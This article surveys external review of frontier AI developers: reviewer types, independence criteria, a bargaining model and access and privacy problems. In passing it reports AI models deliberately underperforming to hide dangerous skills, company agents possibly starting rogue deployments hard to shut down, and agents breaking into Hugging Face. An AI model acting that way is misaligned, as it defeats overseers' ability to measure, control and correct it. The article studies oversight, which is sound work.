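# External AI review boards: independence, incentives and bargaining power with developers

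## How outside review of AI developers works

In external review, people outside an AI company examine its models or how it manages their risks. The companies reviewed are mostly the few that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Reviewers include non-profit research groups, government institutes, consulting firms and advisory councils. One reviewer might test how well an unreleased model can hack, while another might only read the company's own risk assessment and look for flaws in its argument. Most of this review is voluntary. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice that relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which largely control what outsiders assess, who assesses it and what the public can read.

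### The case for outside review

The argument for outside review starts from the fact that a hospital or a legislator sees only the finished product and whatever its developer chooses to publish. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, neither can tell whether the developer softened or omitted an unwelcome test result. Publishing everything would be a poor remedy, because some details would help attackers or competitors and others take an expert to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for showing outsiders confidential material and having them report their conclusions.

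Developers also gain from a favourable verdict. A company that finds its model too dangerous to release has to delay a product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even without such pressure, a close-knit team can dismiss its own doubts. There is some evidence that outside reviewers catch problems developers miss. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers fixed before launch, though nobody knows how many problems the institutes missed.

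Developers still need to do their own testing. In March 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, judged internal evaluations "more mature and robust" than independent ones and noted that companies have better access to the relevant material. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving. BSA, a trade group for software companies, had warned the agency that forcing firms to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. BSA's members have an interest in avoiding such a requirement, but the concern is reasonable.

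The judgement on maturity is old for this field, and outside evaluators have since become more rigorous. The gap in resources has been harder to close. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain it to give serious help with biological or cyber attacks. This required large training experiments that few organisations outside the major labs can run. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company therefore ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

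### Four kinds of reviewer

A standing review board is a chartered group of outside members that a company sets up to advise it over a long period. It usually works on a theme or a series of questions, while other reviewers assess a single model. For example, OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI helps guide the company's work on mental health. Such a board normally gives advice, and the company decides what to do with it.

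Hired auditors are firms that a developer engages for a particular job. Strictly speaking, an auditor checks a company's records, technology and claims against a stated standard and reports whether they meet it. The developer can use a good result to reassure customers, and a bad one may bring legal trouble where the law requires the audit. In practice, people use the term more loosely. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture for work that will include trying to break its models' safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended, which is closer to testing than to auditing. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Several US states are also experimenting with independent verification organisations, private bodies that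 a government would license to check AI systems against set criteria.

Non-profit evaluators set themselves up, usually to study a particular class of risk. The most prominent is METR, which studies whether AI systems could act autonomously in dangerous ways. METR says it is funded by donations, though developers have given it access to models and let it use them for free. It can publish alarming findings and recommend remedies, but it cannot require a company to adopt them.

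The fourth kind of outside reviewer is a government body. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart the same month. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and was renamed again in October 2026. Both institutes test advanced models, often before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the reviewing themselves, and would rather have private reviewers do it under public supervision.

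### Producing facts, interpreting evidence, certifying compliance

Outside reviews differ in the work done as well as in who does it. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, complains that the literature on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, keeps treating generating new facts and analysing existing evidence as one job, though they require different skills. Certifying compliance is a third job.

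Reviewers need access to a model to produce facts about it. Evaluators measure, for instance, how long a software task the model can complete unaided, or how well it handles practical problems in virology. To test for dangerous skills, they may need a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, because refusals reveal little about what the model knows. They may also need its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to see whether it is deliberately underperforming. Readers have to trust that the evaluator ran the test competently and reported the results honestly. Once a model is public, other researchers can sometimes check the results by repeating the test, although evaluators often keep their test material secret.

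Reviewers need documents and conversations with staff to interpret a developer's evidence. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models committing sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR assessed that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It read the unredacted draft, sample data and a critique by one of Anthropic's teams. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its verdict to depend on, then followed up with written questions and calls with staff. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, after Anthropic revised its report to address many of the earlier complaints. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic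 might be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would expose a misaligned model.

A reader of that review has to trust METR's judgement and also the honesty and completeness of what Anthropic handed over. METR could not publish the company's answers to its checklist. Competent people can also disagree about this sort of evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

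Certification needs a standard, and enough access to records, systems and staff to see whether the company meets it. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version of a system and to stated uses and conditions, so a new version would need another review. Certification is worth little if the standard is weak, and for the largest risks standards barely exist. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured claims about safety that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. An auditor today can therefore certify much more confidently that a company ran the tests it promised than that its model is safe. Illinois has legislated for something close to the first of these. From 2028, large developers there must undergo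 an annual outside audit, which the statute, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), defines as an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

### One review from start to finish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a useful example because it describes the terms of the review in unusual detail. METR reviewed AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Some of the terms were better for METR than reviewers normally get.

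An outside review begins with the developer's decision to allow it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the company typically either opts in to a review or commissions and pays for one, and it controls the terms in both cases. The four companies in METR's pilot chose to take part.

The developer and reviewer next discuss which risks and models the review will cover and when in development it will take place. The developer has more say over timing because it knows which models are coming and when. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, objects that by then the company may already have been using the model internally for a long time. METR's pilot covered each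 company as a whole and was not timed to model releases.

The developer usually drafts the contract that sets the terms of a review, and the reviewer decides whether to sign it. OpenAI's reviewers agree to keep information confidential and must get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes anything they create or discover by using an unreleased model and, according to excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements, the contract itself. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the result.

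The developer then decides how much access to give the reviewer. In the pilot, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. This was more access than most evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most could only send a model questions and read its replies, as any customer can.

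Reviewers have the clearest control over the testing stage, where they choose the methods and judge the results within the time and access available. METR combined its own experiments with what the companies told it, and sorted the evidence by whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

METR first wrote a private report of its findings for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until a company had approved some of that information for disclosure, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR decided whether to mention these changes, and did so only where it considered the missing material highly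 relevant to its conclusions.

A review may change after the developer comments on it, and it may also lead the developer to revise its own documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the version of 11 February and the other covered a revised version METR received on 3 March. An appendix described how the reviews differed. Most reviews lack such a record, though readers can learn a good deal from one.

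Reviews differ most in who decides on publication. METR decided for the pilot. The companies saw a draft a week ahead, as notice, and METR made minor edits after hearing from them. The pilot's published conclusion was that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against a serious effort to shut them down. In other reviews, the developer holds a veto. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the work published as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions.

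After an outside review, the developer decides, with few exceptions, what happens to the model. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, traced what companies did about the findings in 449 evaluation reports. Of the 179 findings it classed as significant risks, 154 had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. This test is strict because a repair counts only if the company documents it and credits the finding. Companies surely fix some things quietly, but outsiders can't check those fixes. Governments took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings in some form, and took binding action in one case.

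Outside review is a pressing question in December 2026 because AI developers have promised to make it much deeper and are now settling the terms. They made these promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and in pledges to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI signed up its first four assessors on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

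## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer is independent if it can choose its questions, reach its own findings and report them, and if the developer cannot punish or reward it for the result. Working outside the company is not enough, because an outside firm may hope for another contract and an outside researcher may have to submit every draft to the developer for approval.

Developers often use "independent" more narrowly, to mean that reviewers choose their own methods. OpenAI describes independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods, with access that OpenAI supplies. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of outside assessment. Freedom over methods matters because a developer that designs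 the test can choose one its model will pass. But a reviewer with complete freedom over methods could still lose its access after an unwelcome report.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more demanding definition. Under it, evaluators must be free from undue influence by the developer and by whoever supplies their computing power, data and funding. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. An evaluator that can publish whatever it likes but cannot test the next model does not meet this definition.

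### The parts of independence

A reviewer can lose one part of its independence and keep the rest. The most familiar part is financial. A developer can agree to pay the reviewer regardless of the result, as OpenAI does in its contracts, but Brundage and colleagues think this is insufficient because the reviewer may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report.

Operational independence concerns what a reviewer needs to work: access to models and documents, computing power and, for reviewers inside the company, a desk and a login. Even if a developer supplies all this for free, the reviewer can still be dependent, because the developer can withdraw it. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a safety test called Uhura and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It relied partly on free credits from OpenAI and could reach the models only through their commercial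 interfaces. Masakhane chose the questions but could not look inside the models. Adan and colleagues found no documented right to renew the credits and rated Masakhane's independence as partial.

Editorial independence is the reviewer's control over its report, including what to publish and when. Anthropic had the right to redact one of its outside reviews, which limited the reviewers' editorial independence. Anthropic did not use that right, but an unused right to redact can still affect a report if reviewers soften a passage to avoid an argument over it.

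Individual reviewers can also have ties to a developer, even if their organisation takes no money from it. They might have savings in the developer's shares or hope to work there next year. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI hold shares in AI developers. Former employees cannot always sell these shares quickly, because many of the companies are private.

Finally, reviewers and developers may have the same friends, the same training and the same ideas about which risks matter. This can affect a review even if nobody applies pressure, because reviewers who share a developer's assumptions are likely to look where the developer has already looked. Disclosure and recusal do little to prevent this, and Kalkar and colleagues say it is still unclear how to detect or contain ideological conflicts.

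### Appearance, neutrality and competence

Outsiders can partly check whether a developer has power over a reviewer by reading contracts and accounts, but they can rarely tell whether the reviewer yielded to pressure. Accountants therefore distinguish independence in fact, where outside pressure did not affect the work, from independence in appearance, where an informed observer would have no good reason to suspect that it did.

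Most rules on independence deal with how independent a reviewer appears. Brundage and colleagues, for example, treat income from a client as excessive when people could reasonably see it as a threat to the auditor's independence. They also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Focusing on appearance is sensible because a review is supposed to reassure people who cannot examine the evidence themselves, and NTIA called independence crucial to public trust in the results. But under such rules, a timid reviewer with no financial conflicts will look better than a scrupulous one whose past jobs raise doubts.

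Neutrality is different from independence. Kalkar and colleagues define it as starting a review without a preferred finding or an interest in a particular outcome. Neutral evaluators may hold strong views about AI, as long as those views do not determine their findings in advance. A group that campaigns against AI development could be fully independent of a developer without being neutral about its models. A company's own auditors might be neutral, but Brundage and colleagues would not count them as independent even if they worked separately from the product teams.

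Competence is separate from independence, since a reviewer with no ties to anyone can still run a bad test. Forensic laboratories check their staff by giving them cases with known answers, sometimes mixed into ordinary work so that the staff can't tell which are tests. Kalkar and colleagues would like the same for AI evaluators, but report that nobody has yet set up the institutions or criteria to certify evaluators.

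### Three published sets of criteria

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper by Brundage and colleagues, has the most to say about money and people. It recommends that:

- auditors avoid relying on any single client for a material share of their revenue;
- audit firms keep auditing strictly apart from consulting and similar work;
- lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit disclose theirs;
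- people wait for a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction.

Limits on how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client are hard to apply to frontier AI. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned the same from every client would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit, and there may not be ten frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other kinds of work, but they do not propose a figure. They also include no test for a shared outlook in their independence rules, but they hope that a larger and more varied pool of auditors will bring different methods.

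Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, a standard for single evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally have access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. Brundage and colleagues add that AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people must stay out of the evaluation if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company.

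AEF-1 is strong on working conditions, but it applies to one evaluation at a time, and only after the developer has agreed to work with the evaluator. A developer could meet every condition this year and refuse to work with the same evaluator next year.

Adan and colleagues designed their framework, PAAI, to address that gap. The letters stand for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority, which is the say over what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test requires. To judge independence, they ask whether evaluators can:

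- choose what to evaluate without the provider's approval;
- publish without restriction;
- continue their work as new models come out;
- test a model aggressively without risking their access.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never rose above partial independence. Only two projects, run by Sunbird AI in Uganda and the SAfriSenti team in South Africa, controlled both and scored high. This evidence is limited because the sample is small and, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, their definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so the link between infrastructure control and independence is partly true by definition.

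PAAI leaves out transparency, legitimacy and legal protection for auditors, as its designers say. It also has no rule about owning shares in the developer or taking a job there later, so an evaluator with its own computers and a large holding of the developer's stock could do well on it.

Brundage and colleagues' rules, AEF-1 and PAAI can lead to different conclusions about the same reviewer. Suppose a team is funded by grants, holds no shares and publishes freely, but its access to a model expires in three months. The team could satisfy Brundage and colleagues' rules on money and equity, and could meet AEF-1 if three months were long enough for the work. It would fall short under PAAI because it could not continue to the next model.

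Evaluators wrote much of this themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio among the founders of the AI Evaluator Forum, and at least four people, including Stosz, worked on both AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*. They know what evaluators need, but also have an interest in standards their own organisations can meet. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, but was still working out its own requirements in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be.

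### Hard cases

METR takes no payment from developers, but it needs their cooperation to study unreleased models. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that this dependence makes evaluators subordinate to the companies. The essay reports that unnamed insiders feel unable to criticise developers publicly for fear of losing access. It also quotes METR's chief executive as saying that, under confidentiality agreements, the group had lacked formal authority to alert anyone to concerns.

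The anonymous testimony is hard to weigh, and ControlAI competes with evaluators for donations. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, which a wholly subordinate group would be unlikely to do. Still, outsiders can't see the criticisms an evaluator decided not to make. METR is best described as financially independent of developers but operationally dependent on them. Redwood Research is in a safer position. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, one of its members wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. A group that relies less on developers risks less by offending them, though it may also see less of their work.

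A well-paid auditor with many clients can survive losing any one developer, and it may be rich enough to buy its own computing power. But if all its clients are AI developers, a reputation for severity could cost it business across the industry. A large consulting firm avoids this by earning most of its money elsewhere, but it may want to sell the developer other services. Kalkar and colleagues would bar reviewers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. An auditor's independence therefore depends less on the size of its fee than on what else it hopes to sell, and to whom.

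Many reviewers used to work for AI developers. Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, previously ran policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR's chief executive worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. A past job can leave someone with shares, loyalties, a grievance or useful knowledge, and each calls for a different response. A reviewer who holds shares can sell them or stay out of the review. Cooling-off periods exist because loyalty may weaken with time, but knowledge of a company's systems also goes out of date. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit that someone else leads. They admit that this person could lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

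If a developer might buy its reviewer, the reviewer's owners have a reason to please it, because the sale could make them rich. The usual equity rules don't cover this, since they apply to shares that the auditor holds in the developer. General rules on disclosing financial ties might, but only if they included talks as well as completed deals. If the developer discussed a purchase privately and the reviewer never knew, the idea could not have affected the findings, though it would still look bad once it came out. A cooling-off period for the whole firm, banning any sale for some years after a review, would remove most of the temptation.

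Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, but they often need its consent to test its models. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, describes voluntary testing agreements between the American institute CAISI and five companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Institutes also answer to politicians, who may want to attract AI investment or punish a company they dislike. The British institute's website, quoted in the ControlAI adviser's essay, listed a chief technology officer who was also the prime minister's AI adviser. That tie may help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them, but it also gives the institute a reason to avoid embarrassing the government.

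A definition of independence that covers only the reviewer's relationship with the developer leaves out political pressure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that licenses reviewers may need protection from political shifts and from government limits on budgets and pay. Neither group offers a test for whether an institute has given in to political pressure.

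### The shared outlook of evaluators and developers

There are few qualified evaluators, and many of them know the people they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading developers. The researchers warn of an ideological "monoculture", in which both groups belong to similar schools of thought about AI risk.

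The ControlAI adviser gives three reasons to worry about reviewers' independence. Reviewers who share the developers' culture will test for the same failures. Reviewers with friends at the companies will want to look reasonable to them. And reviewers who might later work at a developer could damage their own careers by criticising it.

Kalkar and colleagues are more concerned about which questions get asked. They argue that the field concentrates on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglects ordinary harms in workplaces, schools and public services. A reviewer can then be formally independent but still work largely on the developers' terms. Two of the four run a project that tests AI in everyday use, so they would benefit if the field broadened. That doesn't make them wrong, but a fully independent reviewer could also reasonably prioritize catastrophic risk.

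International testing provides some evidence that a wider group of reviewers asks different questions. In 2025 government AI institutes, led by Britain's and Singapore's, jointly tested how safely AI agents behaved in several languages. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other institute besides the leaders contributed new tasks. The leaders' tools scored the results, however, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages. The records show that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools, but Adan and colleagues caution that they can't show that this division of authority caused the errors.

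Defenders of the current evaluators reply that expertise is rare. One commenter on the ControlAI adviser's essay compares the evaluators to financial regulators, who often hire from Wall Street because they need people who understand it. The commenter would prefer that critics cite bad decisions rather than reviewers' former employers, but accepts that reviewers' fear of losing access is a better objection.

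An outsider without this expertise may also be easier to mislead. A model can do well on a test because its developer trained it on the questions, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous skill. An auditor who didn't know about these problems might accept a reassuring score without asking for the records that would show it was misleading. They would have to rely on the developer to explain the evidence, which would make them much less independent in practice.

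The two sides are partly talking about different stages of a review. A shared outlook does the most harm when reviewers decide what to investigate, while expertise matters most once they start testing, which favours mixed teams. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to work with specialists in the places where people use AI. They cite a proposal in which disability advocates would help attack a system to find its failures. Mixed teams only help if these added members have authority over what the review covers. Kenya's institute had a say in the questions, but there is no record of it running the models itself.

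## Why developers usually set the terms

A developer and a reviewer negotiate over access, time, secrecy and publication. If they fail to agree, the developer might release its model anyway, and the reviewer might go back to studying public models. The side with the better fallback can hold out for better terms.

### A simple model of the bargain

In the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, two parties choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains. A party's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus its fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. If the parties have equal bargaining weights and can transfer value one for one, each gets its fallback plus half of the surplus, which is the agreement's total value minus the two fallbacks combined.

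Suppose a review is worth 100 in total to a developer and a reviewer. The developer gets a credible endorsement and perhaps a safer model, and the reviewer gets access and influence. Without an agreement, the developer would still have 70, because it can sell the model anyway, and the reviewer would have 10. An agreement therefore adds 20. The Nash bargaining solution chooses the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here each side gains 10, for a product of 100, which leaves the developer with 80 and the reviewer with 20. If they split the total 85 to 15 instead, the gains would be 15 and 5, and the product would fall to 75.

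If a law forbids release without a review, the developer's fallback drops to 20, which might be the value of using the model internally. The surplus grows to 70 and the split becomes 55 and 45. The split changes because the developer now has much more to lose if the talks fail, even though the review is worth no more than before.

A regulator could instead leave developers free to release and offer legal relief, worth 20, to those that accept a review. The agreement is then worth 120, the fallbacks stay at 70 and 10, and the split is 90 and 30.

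| Case | Value of agreement | Developer's fallback | Reviewer's fallback | Surplus | Developer gets | Reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | 100 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| No release without review | 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Voluntary review with legal relief | 120 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 30 |

Because the two sides split the surplus evenly, the gap between what they get always equals the gap between their fallbacks. Legal relief makes the reviewer better off but still leaves it 60 behind the developer. The ban cuts the gap to 10. A developer would therefore lobby for the relief and against the ban.

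The units are illustrative, and real terms are harder to divide, since a reviewer cannot receive 45% of a right to publish. The calculation also assumes equal weights, but a side that can wait longer will often get more than half of the surplus. Finally, it leaves out the public, which bears much of the risk but takes no part in the negotiation. A developer and a reviewer could both be happy with an agreement under which the public learns nothing.

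### Where the developer's advantage comes from

Developers have a good alternative to accepting a reviewer's terms, mainly because they can release a model without any outside review. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, write that evaluators have "minimal bargaining power", since a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse them without consequences. This was still largely true in the United States in late 2026. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. California passed a scheme in September 2026 to designate verification organisations, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require any developer to use one. When OpenAI signed up its first four assessors in November, Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody was forcing it to. However, public pledges make refusing more embarrassing than it was in 2025.

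A developer that needs a review may be able to choose who does it. Suppose release without review is illegal, but a rival reviewer would accept terms that leave the developer with 60. The developer's fallback in talks with the first reviewer is then 60 instead of 20, and the first reviewer gets 25 instead of 45. Each reviewer can therefore have little bargaining power even when the law requires review.

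It is unclear how much choice developers have. In October 2026 Anthropic named METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as its evaluators, and was talking to several other organisations. But few organisations can do this work well, and they have different expertise, so a biosecurity group cannot easily replace one that studies rogue AI agents. Developers probably have the most choice for routine work, such as checking whether a company followed its own procedures.

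Developers control how much access evaluators get to their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access includes all of the internal workings and lets the evaluator retrain the model. At the end of 2025, most evaluators still had only black-box access, which makes it easier to miss a dangerous skill that the model has but does not show in ordinary use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means.

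A few evaluators have since obtained much more access. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. But an evaluator inside a company still depends on the goodwill of the staff who explain things to it, as a dispute at OpenAI illustrates. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation.

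Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three fired researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI included METR among its four assessors the following month, so the worst of the researchers' fears did not come true. But other employees may now be more guarded when an evaluator asks them a question.

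The developer knows far more about its model than the reviewer does, including what it has left out. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The web has a collection of TikZ animals, which the model may have seen in training, so the drawing may be weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears. Only someone who can inspect the training data can check whether the collection was in it. A developer could also give evaluators one version of a model and release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest labelling each version with a unique identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

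Even auditors with official authority do not always get the records they need. Kalkar and colleagues cite an audit of an algorithm used by Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for its data. The agency failed to give the state auditor credible, complete and timely records.

Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators generally get days rather than weeks, though some assessments last more than 20 working days. In 2025, Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with only a few days has little chance to design tests for the particular model, or to work out whether a strange result came from the model or from a bug. A developer close to a launch is also short of time, but this weakens its bargaining position only if it needs the review to launch.

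Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can lose their accounts or face legal action. Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to break them, which the terms of service often forbid. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarises a review of seven leading developers. None offered comprehensive protection for outside research, and companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws.

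There is less evidence of lawsuits. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection, which suggests that few people had documented any. But the threat of a lawsuit can deter researchers even if nobody sues, and the researchers it deters leave no record.

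Funding affects the reviewer's fallback. A group funded by donations can turn down a bad agreement and keep operating, while one that needs a developer's fee or free computing credits may have to accept. In the original example, a grant that raised the reviewer's fallback from 10 to 20 would raise its share from 20 to 25. A grant that raised the fallback above 30 would leave no surplus, so no review would take place. As long as review is voluntary, a reviewer can become only slightly stronger before the developer prefers to do without it.

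A lack of computing power is a more basic constraint in poorer countries. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

### When the developer can watch the test

Evaluators usually reach a model through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could in principle record every question they ask. Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting conflict a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need to see training data that the developer guards as a trade secret. The developer wants to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, but may learn the test questions by watching. If those questions end up in the training data, the model can score well without being any safer.

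One analogy is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars carried software that recognised the official test from cues such as steering wheel position and changed how the emissions controls worked. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

The possibility that developers could cheat in this way has already affected how people test models, though Bucknall and colleagues do not show that any developer has done so. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used a "semi-private" set of questions for OpenAI's o3 model and did not send their fully private set through the company's interface. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data. It is unclear whether evaluators get the same promise, or could check that a company had kept it.

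A neutral intermediary could see the secrets of both the developer and the reviewers and pass on only what each needs, though developers would have to give up some control. Secure hardware might eventually make a trusted intermediary unnecessary, but an early demonstration could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

Keeping test methods secret from developers can also make the tests less effective. After the group now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's researchers said they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than give developers more information about the test. That seems right for tests a developer could train on. Secrecy matters less when the reviewer is reading a company's risk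 assessment, because there are no test questions to protect.

### The developers' case for keeping control

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the fullest statement of the developers' position. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, and to prove first that they can protect it. It is particularly concerned about training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

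Lesser forms of access carry risks too. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could use next-word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

Evaluators are plausible targets for attack. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

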